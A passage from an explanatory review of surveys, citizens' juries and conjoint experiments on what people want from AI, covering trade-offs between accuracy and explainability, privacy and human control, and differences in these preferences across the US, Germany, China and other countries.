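The wider public seems to have different worries. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) collected written answers from 330 people matched to the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political views. Lost jobs came up 144 times, far more than any other worry. Misinformation came up 55 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times and overreliance 20 times. Everyday errors, the top concern among Claude users, were not a separate theme, perhaps because people notice them mainly when they use AI a lot. A lack of transparency in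 AI's decisions came up 27 times, so some people think of interpretability without being prompted.

None of these researchers asked everyone separately about goals and values. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) comes closer, at least for human control. In short spoken interviews, American workers described their jobs and how they imagined using AI. They then rated each of their tasks on how much they wanted AI to do it and how much human involvement they wanted. With both ratings, researchers can identify, for example, an accountant who wants AI to prepare every invoice but insists on approving each one before it goes out.

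## Experiments that make people trade one value against another

Most of the surveys and interviews so far let people ask for control, accuracy or explanations without giving anything up, such as the time an accountant spends approving every invoice. Jakesch and colleagues made people choose between safety and human autonomy, but learned only which value each person preferred, not how strongly. Other researchers have tried to measure the strength of such preferences. Several studied the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, because a simple model that people can follow sometimes makes more mistakes than a complex one that they can't.

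### Interpretability alone and against accuracy

Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between April 2019 and August 2021. In the first study, 170 American crowdworkers each read about 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was for the system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only recommended one.

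The researchers repeated the exercise in January 2021 with samples matched to the census, and replaced "explainable" with "understandable" in case the result depended on the word. The average rating was 3.70 among 258 Americans and 3.68 among 246 Britons, on a scale where 3 meant "moderately important". In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. They were nearly 0.6 points higher when the AI decided who would get something scarce, such as a job or a loan.

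Parole and photo albums differ in more than their stakes, so another study varied the stakes and the scarcity while keeping the use of AI the same. For example, 84 people read about an AI that decides who gets a flu vaccine, with versions for each combination of low or high stakes and plentiful or scarce supplies. Across five uses, high stakes raised the importance people gave to interpretability by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49.

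Another 261 people rated interpretability for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. Their ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.72. Protection against unreliable systems is evidently not the only reason people want explanations.

In the last two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The researchers scored the midpoint as 0 and the accuracy side as negative. Both samples leaned toward accuracy on average, with a mean of −0.36 among 112 crowdworkers and −0.32 in a census-matched sample of 1,344 Americans.

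Both averages lean slightly towards accuracy. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, works out at about 1.4 points in both studies. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 60 per cent would fall on the accuracy side.

High stakes and scarcity had made people rate interpretability as more important, but now they moved people towards accuracy. In the smaller study, where everyone saw all four versions of each use, high stakes moved the average by 0.42 points and scarcity by 0.30. In the larger one, where each person saw only one combination, the shifts were 0.28 and 0.15. Nussberger and colleagues report standardised effects of 0.06 and 0.03 for these shifts, on a measure where researchers usually call 0.2 small. Dividing the shifts by the standard deviation gives about 0.2 and 0.1, which are larger but still small. When the researchers stopped mentioning that stakes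 and scarcity could vary, scarcity no longer had a significant effect.

People's answers can be consistent because the two questions were different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone values an explanation at 2 and accuracy at 3 when the flu is mild, and values them at 4 and 7 when it is deadly. This person rates explanations twice as highly for the deadly flu when asked about them alone, but leans further towards accuracy when asked to choose, because the gap has grown from 1 to 3. Someone refused a vaccine during a deadly outbreak has more reason to ask why, and even more reason to want the right decision. This account fits the results of Nussberger and colleagues, but they did not test it directly, since they report no separate ratings of accuracy.

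The slider's design favoured accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well people understand it, and one that never errs needs little checking. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", which the researchers concede may have made it more attractive. It is therefore surprising that people did not lean further towards accuracy. The result is also little evidence of how people would make realistic choices, such as whether to accept 85 per cent accuracy instead of 95 in return for an explanation.

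A deeper problem with asking people to assume that a system is accurate is that, in practice, someone has to find out whether it is, and understanding how it works is one way to do so. Nussberger and colleagues recall a case in which officials gave COVID vaccines to administrators before frontline health workers and blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was in fact a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. Anyone who had accepted an opaque system for its accuracy would have found it harder to discover that the system was simple and worked poorly.

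### Three systems to choose from

Van der Veer and colleagues gave their two citizens' juries more plausible options. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 and considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice decision that depended on whether offenders were likely to reoffend. For each use, the 36 jurors voted for one of three systems, and the table shows the results.

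| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help to explain this pattern, which stakes alone cannot account for because a decision about an offender's future is also serious. In the kidney case, one group compared a transplant to a lottery win, where you only need to know that you have won. In recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best person for each job, so accuracy mattered less to them, and they thought rejected applicants could use feedback to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the data were subjective or biased, and thought an explanation would let people challenge a decision and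 help offenders change.

Jurors were therefore considering whether there was a right answer for the system to find and whether anyone could use the explanation. People moving a slider may consider the same questions, but researchers see only the position they choose.

The votes also show that people can value an explanation and still give it up. Thirteen jurors said it was at least fairly important for a kidney patient to receive one, but only three voted for a system that gave any explanation. Professionals might also give up explanations if they had to choose. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians did not have to accept lower accuracy in return.

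A sample of 36 jurors is too small to show what share of the public holds each view. In the recruitment case, the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each of the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle system. In the criminal justice case, only two votes separated the top two systems. Jurors who debate together for days also influence one another, so their votes are weaker evidence about the public than answers from 36 people who had never met. The organisers matched the jurors to the census and to the range of public views on automated decisions, but 32 of the 36 came through a job website, and each received £500.

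In the healthcare cases, 64 of 72 votes went to the most accurate system, a preference too strong to blame on the small sample. But the choice of witnesses could have contributed. Jurors in these cases heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other cases, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, but not from applicants or offenders.

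Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, offered 468 online participants a similar choice between three systems. One was 75 per cent accurate and fully transparent, another was 85 per cent accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95 per cent accurate and not transparent at all. Each participant chose on behalf of an organisation, for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting loan repayments or selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

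Overall, people favoured neither transparency nor accuracy. The average choice was 1.99 on a scale from 1 (most transparent) to 3 (most accurate), and the spread of the answers implies that about a third chose each system. As in the juries, people favoured accuracy more in medicine. The researchers' statistical model implies that about 43 per cent chose the most accurate system for the eye disease, compared with about 30 per cent for each of the other purposes.

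Even in medicine, more than half of these participants gave up some accuracy for transparency, which hardly any jurors did. The jurors had five days and heard from people whose health depended on the outcome, whereas the online participants took about two minutes on average to choose. The jurors also knew that the most accurate system would beat a human expert, while the online participants learned only that every system was already in use.

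The system's purpose still predicted individual choices poorly. Together with the experiment's other conditions, it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. People who tend to trust automated systems leaned towards accuracy, and those who enjoy exploring technology leaned towards transparency. Describing the systems by their error rates ("5 per cent") instead of their accuracy ("95 per cent") did not significantly change the choices, which suggests that the word "mistakes" may not have distorted the slider results very much.

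Hunsicker and colleagues put people in the position of an organisation buying a system. Someone whose own loan is at stake might care more about the explanation. In an exploratory experiment, however, Nussberger and colleagues found no such difference between people who imagined being the patient and people who imagined being responsible for the decision.

### How conjoint analysis works

A slider can only set one value against another, whereas conjoint analysis lets researchers weigh several at once.

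In an invented example, a researcher wants to know how much Maya cares about three features of a chatbot: whether it cites sources, deletes her chats and explains its reasoning. Each feature can be present or absent, which makes eight possible chatbots. The researcher shows her only four, chosen so that each feature is present in two of them and, for any two features, every combination of present and absent appears once. Maya rates each chatbot from 1 to 7.

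| Invented chatbot | Cites sources | Deletes chats | Explains reasoning | Maya's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |

The researcher first calculates each feature's part-worth, which is how much it adds to her rating. She rated the two chatbots that cite sources 5.5 on average and the two that don't 2.5, so citing sources is worth 3 points. The same calculation gives 2 points for deleting chats (5 minus 3) and 1 point for explaining (4.5 minus 3.5).

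The next step is to find each feature's range, which is the gap between its best and worst levels. With only two levels, the range is simply the size of the difference between them. A feature with more levels, such as deleting chats at once, after a year or never, has a part-worth for each, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest. The feature's importance is its share of all the ranges added together:

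importance of a feature = range of its part-worths / sum of the ranges of all features

Maya's ranges add up to 6, so sources have an importance of 3/6 (50 per cent), deletion 2/6 (33 per cent) and explanation 1/6 (17 per cent).

These percentages can mislead. They always add up to 100, so someone whose part-worths were all a tenth the size of Maya's would get the same percentages despite hardly caring about any of the features. They also depend on which levels the researcher compares. For example, citing sources would look less important if the alternative were citing fewer sources instead of none.

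The calculation also assumes that each feature adds the same amount whatever else the chatbot offers. Perhaps Maya gave the fourth chatbot a 7 only because it had all three features, and would have been lukewarm about any chatbot with just two. We can't tell from her four ratings whether the assumption holds.

### What an average can hide

Kieslich and colleagues used this method in their March 2021 survey of 1,099 Germans about software for detecting tax fraud. A green tick or a red cross showed whether a system met each of seven principles. Each person rated eight of the 128 possible systems on a seven-point scale. The table shows the average part-worths and the importance of each principle calculated from them.

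| Principle | What a green tick meant | Part-worth | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The tax authority is responsible for harm from false accusations | 0.80 | 19% |
| Fairness | No group is systematically disadvantaged | 0.66 | 15% |
| Privacy | The system uses only the data it needs | 0.66 | 15% |
| Security | Protection against hackers is up to date | 0.66 | 15% |
| Accuracy | The system makes almost no errors | 0.64 | 15% |
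| Explainability | Suspects get an explanation they can understand | 0.57 | 13% |
| Machine autonomy | No human supervises the system | 0.32 | 7% |

Explainability comes close to accuracy here, unlike on the slider. But respondents didn't have to give up one for the other, because a system could have a tick for both. They also compared "almost no errors" with a red cross, so they had to imagine how many errors the worse system would make.

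To test whether the public cares about nearly every value equally, as the averages suggest, Kieslich and colleagues used a statistical method to group people with similar part-worths. They found five groups.

| Group | People | What affected their approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically Concerned | 345 (31%) | All seven principles, about equally |
| Indifferent | 267 (24%) | Nothing very much |
| Safety Concerned | 167 (15%) | Privacy, security and accountability |
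| Fairness Concerned | 166 (15%) | Fairness, accuracy and accountability |
| Human in the Loop | 154 (14%) | Human supervision, which they wanted |

Fewer than a third of respondents resemble the average. A developer who dropped privacy to improve accuracy might please the Fairness Concerned but displease the Safety Concerned, a group of almost the same size. No group gave special priority to explainability. The Fairness Concerned were the youngest, at 41 on average, and trusted AI most. The Human in the Loop group was about nine years older on average and trusted it less.

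The largest group, the Ethically Concerned, gave an average rating of 6.34 to the system ticked for all seven principles and about 2 to each of the others. They may be rejecting any system that falls short on even one principle, rather than valuing each principle separately. The calculation turns such an all-or-nothing demand into seven equal part-worths.

This also affects the surprising result that people liked having no human supervision. The system with seven ticks was unsupervised, and the Human in the Loop group gave it their lowest rating, 2.82. Judging by the average ratings, a tick for machine autonomy lowered that group's approval by about one point and raised the Ethically Concerned group's approval by about the same amount. Outside the Ethically Concerned group, the average effect was close to zero. Some people may have liked a full row of green ticks without remembering that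 one of them meant nobody would check the system's decisions.

Before the analysis, Kieslich and colleagues removed 104 people who had given all eight systems the same rating, because the method explains differences between ratings and theirs had none. Some of these people may truly not have cared about the differences between the systems, while others may just have been clicking through the survey. Adding all 104 to the Indifferent would raise that group's share from 24 to 31 per cent and make it the largest of the five, so the true share probably lies between those two figures. The importance percentages would not change, because adding 104 people with part-worths of zero would shrink every average in the same proportion.

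The number of groups was also partly a choice. The data supported five or eleven, and the researchers chose five because it was easier to interpret. The group sizes are therefore a rough guide to how views differed over one government use of AI, and Germans might divide differently over chatbots.

### The value of an explanation in hiring and medicine

In many conjoint experiments, people choose between two systems instead of rating them, as American job seekers did for Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt. Unlike Kieslich and colleagues, they gave precise error rates, so we can compare the effect of explanations with the effect of errors. A meaningful explanation had a 13-point effect, about the same as wrongly rejecting nine fewer of every 100 qualified applicants. This comparison is inexact because it uses average effects, and some people care much more about explanations than others.

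Job seekers valued an explanation about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. This fits the earlier finding that people rate interpretability highly at every level of accuracy. The right to have a human review a rejection made respondents 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system. They valued neither this right nor the option of a human evaluation from the start more highly when errors were common. However, the researchers did not tell respondents how often appeals succeeded, so they could not judge how many mistakes an appeal would correct.

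Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between medical AI systems. Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, mattered most in 17 of the 30 applications they examined.

Eleven of those studies included explainability. It ranked first in one, with 300 people in South Africa, and last in another, with 396 patients in China. The review classified the South African study as having no feature for effectiveness, so participants never had to choose between explainability and accuracy. In a Danish and a Singaporean study that included both explainability and effectiveness, people cared most about who was responsible for the decision. Accountability similarly ranked first in the German tax survey.

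The choice of levels may also have made accuracy look more important. Zhang and colleagues point to a study in which accuracy ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, while the time needed for a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes. Speed could well have looked more important if the researchers had compared accuracies of 90 and 95 per cent, or waits of half an hour and three weeks.

### Trade-offs with chatbots

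Most of these experiments are about systems that sort or diagnose people. Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, asked 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose between imaginary health chatbots. They collected the answers between December 2022 and February 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Each time, the women could pick one of two chatbots or neither. The chatbots differed in accuracy, clarity, practical usefulness, price, the type of information they gave and whether they collected the user's questions and answers.

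Price had a larger effect than any other feature over the range of prices tested, although the researchers report that it hardly mattered and that usefulness and accuracy mattered most. They mistakenly used the effect of a single yuan (0.095), when prices ran from 0 to 20 yuan a month. The effect over the full range is 20 × 0.095, or 1.9.

| Feature | Importance as published | Importance with the full price range |
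|---|---|---|
| Practical usefulness | 28% | 19% |
| Accuracy (60 to 100 per cent) | 24% | 17% |
| Clear wording | 24% | 16% |
| Type of information | 19% | 13% |
| Price | 2% | 34% |
| Collection of questions and answers | 2% | 1% |

With the correct range, price is the most important feature by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the mistaken ranking, listing this study among those in which effectiveness came first.

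The order of the other features is unaffected, and clarity matters almost as much as accuracy. Clarity here meant easy wording, which is also what most PRISM respondents meant when they asked for an AI they could understand. The women could not ask for a chatbot that shows how it reaches its answers. Raising accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent brought more than half of the benefit of raising it from 60 to 100, and differences between 70 and 90 per cent barely affected the women's choices. All the women were gynaecology patients at one hospital, so their priorities may differ from those of women who are well.

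Some people would give up accuracy to keep a human involved. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, an exploratory study of consultations before surgery, patients preferred less accurate information from a doctor to more accurate information from an AI assistant alone. But the text and a figure caption label the two options in opposite ways, so the direction of this result is uncertain.

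All of these choices were hypothetical and may not carry over to real conversations. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM participants' priorities with their ratings of actual replies. The priorities matched the qualities they saw in the replies but had almost no relation to measurable features of the text.

How much people value privacy seems to depend on the kind of data involved. For the women in Hebei, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot collected questions and answers. But *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that users were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their emails, search history or devices in return for better service, even when the offer included a subscription worth $200 a month. A patient who types a question about her symptoms has chosen to share it, but access to her inbox would also expose messages she never meant the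 chatbot to see.

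## Comparisons between countries and cultures

In the medical experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, explainability ranked first in a South African study and last in a Chinese one. The two groups chose between different systems with different features, so we can't conclude that South Africans care more about explanations. A fair comparison needs the same questions in each country and more people per country than ValueCompass had.

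The Moral Machine, an early attempt at a global comparison, was a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, after collecting about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Players generally spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. But the players chose themselves and were not a representative sample of their countries. Those who gave their details were mostly young men with a college education. A student in Lagos who plays the game may have more in common with a student in Berlin than with most Nigerians, and adding millions of similar players would not fix that. The game also gave players no way to say that the car should explain its decisions.

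### Accuracy, safety and fairness in Germany and the United States

A more recent comparison used better samples and covered more ordinary qualities. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how important four criteria were "when choosing AI-enabled services". The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The last column shows the gap between the two countries that remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, politics, AI use and views on free speech.

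| Criterion | What respondents read about | US | Germany | Gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Consistently accurate and reliable information or results | 6.02 | 5.14 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Safety | Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Bias mitigation | Efforts to reduce bias and treat groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
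| Aspiration | Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 | 0.12 | Not significant |

Americans put accuracy first, while Germans put safety first. Safety's lead among Germans is only 0.15 points, but with 1,800 respondents it is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy here is close to truthfulness, in the sense of getting facts right. None of the four criteria covers interpretability or human autonomy.

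Support falls from accuracy to aspiration in both countries, but about twice as far in the United States (1.47 points against 0.71). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected support to fall because almost everyone wants a tool that works and does no harm, while people disagree about what is fair and even more about what society should become. For example, if someone asks an image generator for a group of surgeons, an accurate picture would show the mix of men and women found in real hospitals, while an aspirational one might show equal numbers even where most surgeons are men. Many people may not want an AI company to decide which ideal the picture should follow.

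With other traits held constant, women rated safety 0.51 points higher than men did, about twice the adjusted gap between the United States and Germany. Women also rated bias mitigation 0.34 points higher. Both gender gaps were larger in the United States than in Germany.

Supporters of the Democratic Party and of the German Greens rated all four criteria higher than other respondents did. People on the left also gave higher ratings to accuracy, safety and bias mitigation. Being more conservative was more positively associated with ratings of aspiration in the United States than in Germany (interaction 0.15). This is odd if "aspirational" suggests a progressive agenda, as the researchers assumed, but the question mentioned only "positive societal values", which an American conservative could have taken to mean family or faith.

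Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the strongest supporters of free speech rated bias mitigation slightly higher than others did, and accuracy and safety higher too. The researchers had expected this group to resist bias mitigation, since such people often oppose the moderation of social media. They suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech that deserves protection. It's also possible that respondents didn't think of these criteria as restrictions, because the descriptions mention fairness and safety but not refusals or censorship.

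### Values, scale habits or survey panels

Americans gave higher average ratings on every criterion. They may demand more of AI, or people in different countries may use rating scales differently, so that a German might choose 5 where an American who feels the same way would choose 6.

If Americans simply tended to give higher ratings, the gap between the countries would be about the same for each criterion, but it ranges from 0.12 to 0.88 points. One way to correct for such a tendency is to subtract each country's average across all four criteria, which is 5.44 in the United States and 4.90 in Germany. Accuracy is then 0.58 points above the American average but only 0.24 above the German one, while safety is 0.21 above the American average and 0.39 above the German one. If Americans do care more about all four criteria, however, this correction removes that difference too.

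A habit among Americans of choosing extreme answers is harder to rule out. It would push every American average further from 4, the middle of the scale, and widen the gap most for the criteria that people rate highly. We can test this by multiplying each German average's distance from 4 by 1.6, which raises the overall German average to the American level.

| Criterion | Germany | Germany, stretched | US |
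|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.14 | 5.82 | 6.02 |
| Safety | 5.29 | 6.06 | 5.65 |
| Bias mitigation | 4.75 | 5.20 | 5.54 |
| Aspiration | 4.43 | 4.69 | 4.55 |

The stretched figures are fairly close to the American ones for accuracy and aspiration, so part of the steeper American fall could come from how people use the scale. But stretching cannot change the order, so safety still ranks first. The different order is therefore better evidence of a difference in values than the higher American scores are.

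Germans also scored higher than Americans on support for free speech (5.87 against 5.56), so they don't avoid the top of a scale when they feel strongly. This only partly rules out that Germans use the scale more cautiously, because they may support free speech so much more strongly than Americans that the caution doesn't show.

The two survey panels are another possible cause. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and party, and Germans through Bilendi, with quotas for age, gender and region. Members of the two panels may differ in ways the quotas don't cover. Because each country had only one panel, we can't separate the effect of the panel from that of the country.

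The wording of the question could also have lowered the German scores. It asked what mattered when choosing AI services, and 27 per cent of the German respondents never used any, compared with 11 per cent of the Americans. People who don't plan to choose an AI service have little reason to rate any criterion as very important. In Germany, people who seldom used AI gave much lower ratings than frequent users did, while in the United States ratings differed little with use, so the gap between the countries is narrower among frequent users. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch see this as a sign that opinions settle once a technology becomes part of daily life. They may be right, but testing this would require data from more than two countries.

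Forced choices avoid the problem of rating scales. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia each chose between two AI systems 11 times. Each system had four features drawn from the eleven principles in the review by Jobin and colleagues. Overall, people favoured privacy, fairness and transparency most, and sustainability and solidarity least, but preferences varied between countries.

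The researchers recruited the Americans, Germans and Australians through the same panel, Prolific, so one of the doubts about the survey by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch doesn't apply to comparisons between these three groups. The Chinese participants came from a different panel. Age is still a problem, since the Americans were 42 on average and the Germans 34, and nearly a third of the Americans but only 7 per cent of the Germans were 50 or over. Forced choices also have a problem similar to the one with scales. If people in one country choose more haphazardly, perhaps because they are in a hurry, all their preferences will look weaker.

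### Fifteen values in Estonia, Germany and Sweden

Germans also gave the lowest ratings in an earlier European survey. In October and November 2021, researchers asked 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden to rate the importance of fifteen values for AI from 1 to 5. The average was 4.17 in Estonia, 3.97 in Sweden and 3.73 in Germany. The same company ran the survey in all three countries, so differences between panels are less likely to explain the gap here, although only about 16 per cent of the people it invited took part. The averages also call for some caution, because the researchers report an overall average above 4.16, but the three national averages imply about 3.9.

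Respondents rated security, accountability, privacy, equality, justice and transparency highest. Explainability and autonomy were in the next group, and efficiency was near the bottom. Monitoring came last, probably because respondents read that it meant effective control of human behaviour. The list did not include truthfulness or accuracy.

The researchers suggest that Estonians gave high ratings because digital technology is part of their country's image, and that Germans gave low ones because of their long public debate about personal data. The explanation for Germany is unconvincing, because such a debate should make people keener on privacy and accountability, yet Germans rated accountability lowest of the three countries. A difference between countries in the habit of choosing extreme answers fits the results rather well, since the countries differed most over security and accountability,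 which all three rated highly, and least over solidarity and diversity, which got lower ratings.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups items if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the others highly, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying attitude. They settled on four groups.

| Factor | Main values in it | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of personal interests | Privacy, security, accountability, explainability, autonomy | 28% |
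| Universal solidarity | Monitoring, solidarity, welfare, interoperability (systems working across settings) | 17% |
| Diversity and sustainability | Diversity, equality, justice, sustainability | 15% |
| Efficiency | Efficiency | 7% |

These shares measure how much of the variation in people's answers each factor accounts for, so the top factor is not necessarily the one people care about most. People who wanted explainability also tended to want privacy, security and autonomy. They may see an explanation as protection, as the English jurors did when they wanted offenders to be able to challenge a decision.

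Diversity and sustainability was the only factor on which the three countries did not differ significantly. Comparing countries on any of these factors assumes that people in each country group the values in the same way. A common rule for deciding how many factors to keep gave four in Sweden, three in Estonia and two in Germany, which suggests that they don't. If Germans don't see monitoring and welfare as belonging together, a German score for "universal solidarity" adds up answers that have little to do with each other. Efficiency is also doubtful as a factor, since it consists of a single question.

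### Control over AI and connection with it

Most surveys test whether other people share values taken from Western ethics guidelines. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from a theory in cultural psychology. In this theory, people with an independent view of the self see themselves as separate from their surroundings and try to shape them, while people with an interdependent view see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. The researchers expected people with an independent view to want control over AI, and people with an interdependent view to want a connection with it.

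A pilot study with 373 people tested the theory's starting point. Participants chose among seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes showed how much a person influences the environment and how much the environment influences the person. Chinese participants wanted the environment to have more influence than European Americans and African Americans did.

In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China each read about one imaginary future AI, such as one that manages a home, supports a team or protects wildlife. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it. They also read nine pairs of descriptions and chose the one in each pair that better matched their ideal AI. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published averages for three of those pairs.

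| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Wanted AI to have autonomy, not "little autonomy" | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Wanted AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Wanted AI to set the terms on which it interacts with people | 20% | 20% | 52% |

European Americans considered control far more important than connection. Chinese respondents rated control almost as highly as connection and well above the middle of the scale, so many of them must have wanted both human control and an AI with autonomy. This is possible if the AI takes the initiative but people can still stop it.

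Differences in how the two groups use rating scales can't easily explain this pattern. A tendency to give high ratings would have raised both Chinese scores, but one was lower than the corresponding European American score. A tendency to avoid extreme answers would have pulled both scores towards 3, but the Chinese and European American scores for connection were on opposite sides of 3.

The samples are a bigger concern. Seventy per cent of the Chinese respondents were men, compared with 46 per cent of the European Americans. The Chinese respondents were also almost nine years younger on average and reported higher positions on the income scale. Ge and colleagues recruited them in Beijing through a different survey company. A third of the Chinese participants failed the attention checks, compared with about a tenth of the European Americans. The differences between the groups remained significant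 when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the participants who failed these checks. But the Chinese sample still can't represent China as a whole, because it consisted of young, fairly well-off people in Beijing.

African Americans rated control about as highly as European Americans did, but rated connection 0.52 points higher. Chinese respondents rated connection 0.68 points higher than African Americans did. A single average for all Americans would have hidden the difference between the two American groups.

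Ge and colleagues did not ask about any particular product, and a person who likes the idea of an AI with feelings might be annoyed by a real chatbot that claims to have them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether these preferences predict how people behave with AI.

### Shared words with different meanings

Researchers usually check translated questionnaires by back-translation, as *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* did for its Chinese and German versions. One person translates the English text, a second translates the result back into English without relying on the original, and the researchers compare the two English versions and retranslate any phrase that has changed. This catches mistranslations, but it cannot show whether people in different countries understand a correctly translated word, such as "connection", differently.

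For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (2025), Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues held small-group discussions with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany in July and August 2024. Over several hours, the groups tried out generative AI, imagined its consequences, described a future they would like and worked out how to reach it. Each group chose to discuss education, public services or the arts.

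Participants in the three countries agreed most on the requirement of accessibility. In Nigeria, they mainly meant that AI tools should be affordable and work despite poor internet connections, and that teachers should know how to use them. In Japan and Germany, participants talked more about digital literacy, meaning the skills to use AI well, and Japanese participants worried especially about inequality between people who can use AI and people who can't. A survey could have hidden these differences, because all of them could have rated "accessibility" as very important. A company might then have responded with a training course, which wouldn't help a Nigerian student who can't afford internet data.

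The groups in all three countries also wanted accurate and unbiased output. Protecting privacy came up in three of the five German groups, one of the five Nigerian groups and none of the four Japanese ones. This is weak evidence of a difference between the countries, because the groups discussed different topics. All five Nigerian groups chose education, while two of the German groups chose public services, where the state handles people's personal records.

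The method may have added to the differences. To start the discussion, organisers gave participants news reports from their own country, so a group's concerns could partly reflect which articles it had read. Researchers from each country then analysed their own country's discussions before the three teams agreed on common categories. The participants were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and 38 of the 46 in Japan and Germany had a degree. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that the participants represent their countries.

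Privacy can mean different things in different cultures. *Lost in Translation* (2026), an interview study on how ethical values for AI carry over between cultures, reports that in many settings people negotiate privacy within relationships and shared spaces, instead of seeing it as each person's control over their own data. One interviewee said that in "eastern and indigenous cultures" people think of privacy as a group. That is a very broad claim, but the distinction matters for design. In a family that shares one phone and one chatbot account, a daughter may not mind her sister seeing what she asked about a rash, but may object strongly to an insurer seeing it. Keeping each user's data separate from every other user's would not help this family.

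*Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025) argues more broadly that people may act very differently on values with the same name, depending on their circumstances. This makes ratings hard to compare between countries. People who disagree can give similar ratings, as with accessibility, and people who want the same thing can give different ratings because they understood the question differently.

### How much depends on the country

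Even a real difference between two national averages is a poor guide to individuals if people within each country disagree widely. The best check on this comes from the International Social Survey Programme, in which research institutes ask samples of adults in many countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed answers from about 42,000 people in 29 countries. On average across the countries, about 60 per cent worried that AI and other machines would take over many jobs within ten years. Fifty-seven per cent would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them.

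Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in these answers. The researchers calculated this share as an intraclass correlation:

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Countries can still differ considerably when only 6 per cent of the variance in answers lies between them. For yes-or-no answers, such as whether a person is worried, researchers usually set the variance within countries at π²/3, or about 3.29, so a 6 per cent share implies a variance between countries of about 0.21. If 60 per cent of people worry in a typical country, the figure would be between about 49 and 70 per cent in roughly two thirds of countries. The actual share of people worried about jobs ranges from about 43 per cent in Finland to 82 per cent in the Philippines. Gaps of that size would matter to a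 company deciding where to introduce driverless taxis, but nationality would still be a poor guide to any one person's opinion.

The exact share is uncertain. Some of the variation within countries is random noise, because some people would answer differently if asked again, which makes the national share look smaller. But the institutes collected the answers at different times between late 2022 and early 2026, as chatbots became common, so part of the apparent difference between countries could be due to when people were asked.

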